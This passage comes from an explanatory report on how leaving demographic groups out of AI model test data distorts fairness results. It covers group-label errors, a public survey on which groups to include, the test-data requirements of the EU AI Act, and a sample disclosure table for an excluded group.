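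Group labels may also be wrong. Andrus and Villeneuve compare three ways to obtain them. Asking people probably gives the most accurate labels, but many decline to answer. Having someone else assign labels from photographs or text fills more gaps but makes more mistakes. Inferring labels statistically takes little effort for large datasets but can add its own bias.

Wrong group labels often make an accuracy gap look smaller. In the three-group example, a model that never trained on group C is 60% accurate for C, 92% for A and 91.4% for A and B combined. Suppose 30% of the records labeled C belong to people in A and B, and the model is 91.4% accurate for them too. Measured accuracy for C would be 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 91.4%, or about 69%. The gap with A would appear to be 23 points instead of 32.

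A large gap measured with poor group labels is therefore still worth reporting. The evaluator should ask a random sample of people to confirm their labels, because poor labels can also exaggerate a gap if the model tends to be wrong about the same people as the labels. Anyone who can't be assigned to a group should still count toward overall accuracy. The best kind of label depends on the harm. Andrus and Villeneuve note that labels assigned by others can be useful when discrimination is likely to depend on how people look to others.

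The strongest reason for an exclusion is that the system will not be used on the group. A hospital that uses a model only on adults doesn't need children in its test data. But the restriction has to work in practice. If the manual limits use to adults but the software still returns a result for a six-year-old's scan, staff may rely on that result. The evaluator can test this by submitting some children's records to see whether the software rejects them.

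A reason for excluding a group also stops being valid if the model's use changes. Simson and colleagues accept that limited resources may force evaluators to test on only part of the population. A state with limited resources could start by using the model only in counties where it has been tested, and test it in other counties before expanding to them.

This reason rarely justifies excluding a racial group. To avoid using a model on one racial group, an agency would have to identify its members and send them through a different process. That process may be slower, and sending people through it because of their race may be illegal discrimination. The reason is better suited to groups defined by age, medical condition or location, for which separate procedures are often lawful and sometimes necessary.

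Having a metric built for two groups is a poor reason to exclude the others, because the evaluator can apply it to each pair of groups in turn. When researchers present a method with two groups for "notational convenience", Simson and colleagues want them to state whether it works for more than two, and want reviewers to insist on an answer. Some bias-reduction methods need two groups for training, but the trained model can usually make predictions for everyone, so the evaluator can test it on everyone. If the model can't make predictions for the other groups, nobody should use it on them.

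Convenience is the weakest reason for excluding a group. If the model is finished and the records already exist, including every group may only require deleting one line of code. A table with nine groups is harder to read than one with two, but the evaluator can put the overall accuracy and the largest gap in a summary and attach the full table.

### What members of the public chose

Simson and colleagues (2025) tested some of these reasons on the public. They placed a survey on a music-themed citizen science website, where visitors first played a game of spotting AI-generated songs. The survey asked how to build and test a model that predicts who has public health insurance. The results cover 534 sessions by 517 people.

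In one question, participants chose which of nine racial and ethnic groups the system should include. The introduction gave privacy, unreliable data and easier analysis as reasons for leaving out small groups, but also explained that those groups would then no longer be represented. About half of the participants chose to keep all nine groups, out of 511 possible combinations.

Some participants also saw each group's share of the data, which was below 0.1% for Alaska Natives. Seeing that a group was tiny made almost no difference to whether they chose to drop it.

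The second most common choice was to use only White people's data. Simson and colleagues suspect that the introduction influenced this answer. The layout may also have contributed, because "White alone" was always the first box on the list, and some people may have ticked only that box before continuing. Participants were also somewhat more likely to include a group if they belonged to it.

The most popular combination of evaluation choices was to test on the overall population and compare every group separately. Among participants who saw the question about test exclusion, that combination also included keeping every group in the test data. Only participants who had left a group out of training saw the question, so the study can't show what most participants thought about test exclusion.

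Simson and colleagues also built all 16,352 models that the survey's design options allowed and tested each one on every group and on the full population. The most popular design, which kept all nine groups in training, came close to the best available combinations of performance and fairness. This shows that an inclusive model can compete with the alternatives, but it doesn't isolate the effect of keeping all the groups, because the design also included other choices.

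The participants were volunteers and do not represent the public. Only 199 of the 534 sessions came from the United States, where the model would be used. Four of those were from American Indian or Alaska Native participants and one was from a Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander participant, so the people most likely to be left out of a test had very little influence on the results.

For the same reason, an agency shouldn't decide on an exclusion by majority vote. The majority could easily vote to drop a group that few voters belong to. Simson and colleagues suggest using public input to rule out unacceptable options and letting developers choose among the rest. An agency could similarly let a panel veto a proposed exclusion, provided the panel includes members of the affected group.

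### What European law requires of test data

The European Union's AI Act sets standards for the data used to develop high-risk AI systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and access to public benefits, and AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, the standards cover test data as well as training data, and apply even to systems that involve no model training.

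*Article 10* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible in view of the system's intended purpose. Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance* also requires identifying gaps in the data that prevent compliance and working out how to address them.

Suppose a developer deletes two ethnic groups from a model's test data, then sells the model to a European agency for assessing everyone who applies for a benefit. The developer would struggle to argue that the test data were as complete as possible for that purpose, because it removed records it had. But if the two groups made up only 0.33% of applicants, it might argue that the remaining data were "sufficiently representative". Article 10 sets no minimum number of people per group and doesn't explicitly mention excluding groups from test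 data, so a regulator or court may have to settle the question.

These requirements do not apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives December 2, 2027 as the starting date for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in Annex I products. Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. A developer that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published, so developers had little official guidance on what "sufficiently representative" means.

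The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the dates, also weakens the claim that privacy rules prevent testing by group. It calls detecting and correcting bias a "substantial public interest" and exceptionally allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as race or religion, when strictly necessary for that purpose. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, explains that the permission also covers organizations that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI systems. For these, the processing must be strictly necessary to prevent unlawful discrimination or risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

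All of them need safeguards for the people whose data they use. The law permits processing the data but does not oblige anyone to reveal their race or religion. A European evaluator who cites privacy as a reason for dropping a group should therefore explain why this permission was not enough.

### A model disclosure

A disclosure should state who was left out and why, how many people were excluded, who made the decision and when, the results with and without the excluded people, and how the exclusion limits the model's use. The example below uses the model that never trained on group C. Suppose that C consists of people with a disability that the model's inputs describe badly, and that the state may lawfully have staff decide their cases instead of the model.

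| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who was left out | Group C, from the training data and from the main results |
| How many | 200 of the 10,000 people in the test data (2%), representing about 20,000 of the state's million residents |
| Why | The model's inputs do not describe this disability well, and the developer had no reliable outcomes for group C to train on. The state will not use the model for this group. |
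| Who decided, and when | The program director, on March 2, before anyone had calculated results by group |
| Results without C | Accuracy 91.4%. Largest gap 2 points (95% interval 0.8 to 3.3). |
| Results with C | Accuracy 90.8%. Largest gap 32 points (95% interval 25 to 39). The model was right about 120 of the 200 people in C, or 60% (95% interval 53% to 67%). |
| Limit on use | Staff decide every case from group C without seeing a prediction. The software rejects records marked C and records with no group marked. The limit stays until a new model passes a test that includes C. |

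The main results leave out C because the state will use the model only for A and B. The evaluator still tested the model on C, after experts had checked the outcomes of the 200 people in that group, so C has its own result. If the state later drops its limit on who the model is used for, the 32-point gap becomes the main result.

The reason should be specific enough for a reader to check. "Data quality" could describe a problem with almost any dataset, but if the stated reason is that some inputs describe the disability badly, a reader can ask the developer which ones. The date of the decision matters because excluding the group after someone had seen the 32-point gap could look like an attempt to hide it. If the decision did come after that, the disclosure should say so.

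The limit on use would require staff to decide about 20,000 cases, and people in C might wait longer than everyone else. The state should plan for both. Without the limit, the model would get roughly 8,000 of those cases wrong. Before launch, the evaluator should submit the 200 test records to the live software and confirm that it rejects all of them.

If C were a racial group, the state might not be able to treat its members differently. It would then have to limit its use of the model for everyone, for example by having staff decide all cases until the model worked well enough for C. The main results would also have to include C, because the model would serve its members too.

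The evaluator should put a short summary of the exclusion beside the headline score, where readers will see it: "Accuracy is 91.4% without group C, which makes up 2% of the test data, and 90.8% with it. The largest gap between groups is 2 points without C and 32 points with it. The state does not use the model for group C."

Sometimes the excluded group's records no longer exist. The evaluator should then write "not measured" for the group and give the possible range for the other results. In this example, the largest gap could be from 2 to 92 points without group C's records, as calculated earlier. The state should therefore keep the limit on use until it has tested the model on new records from group C.
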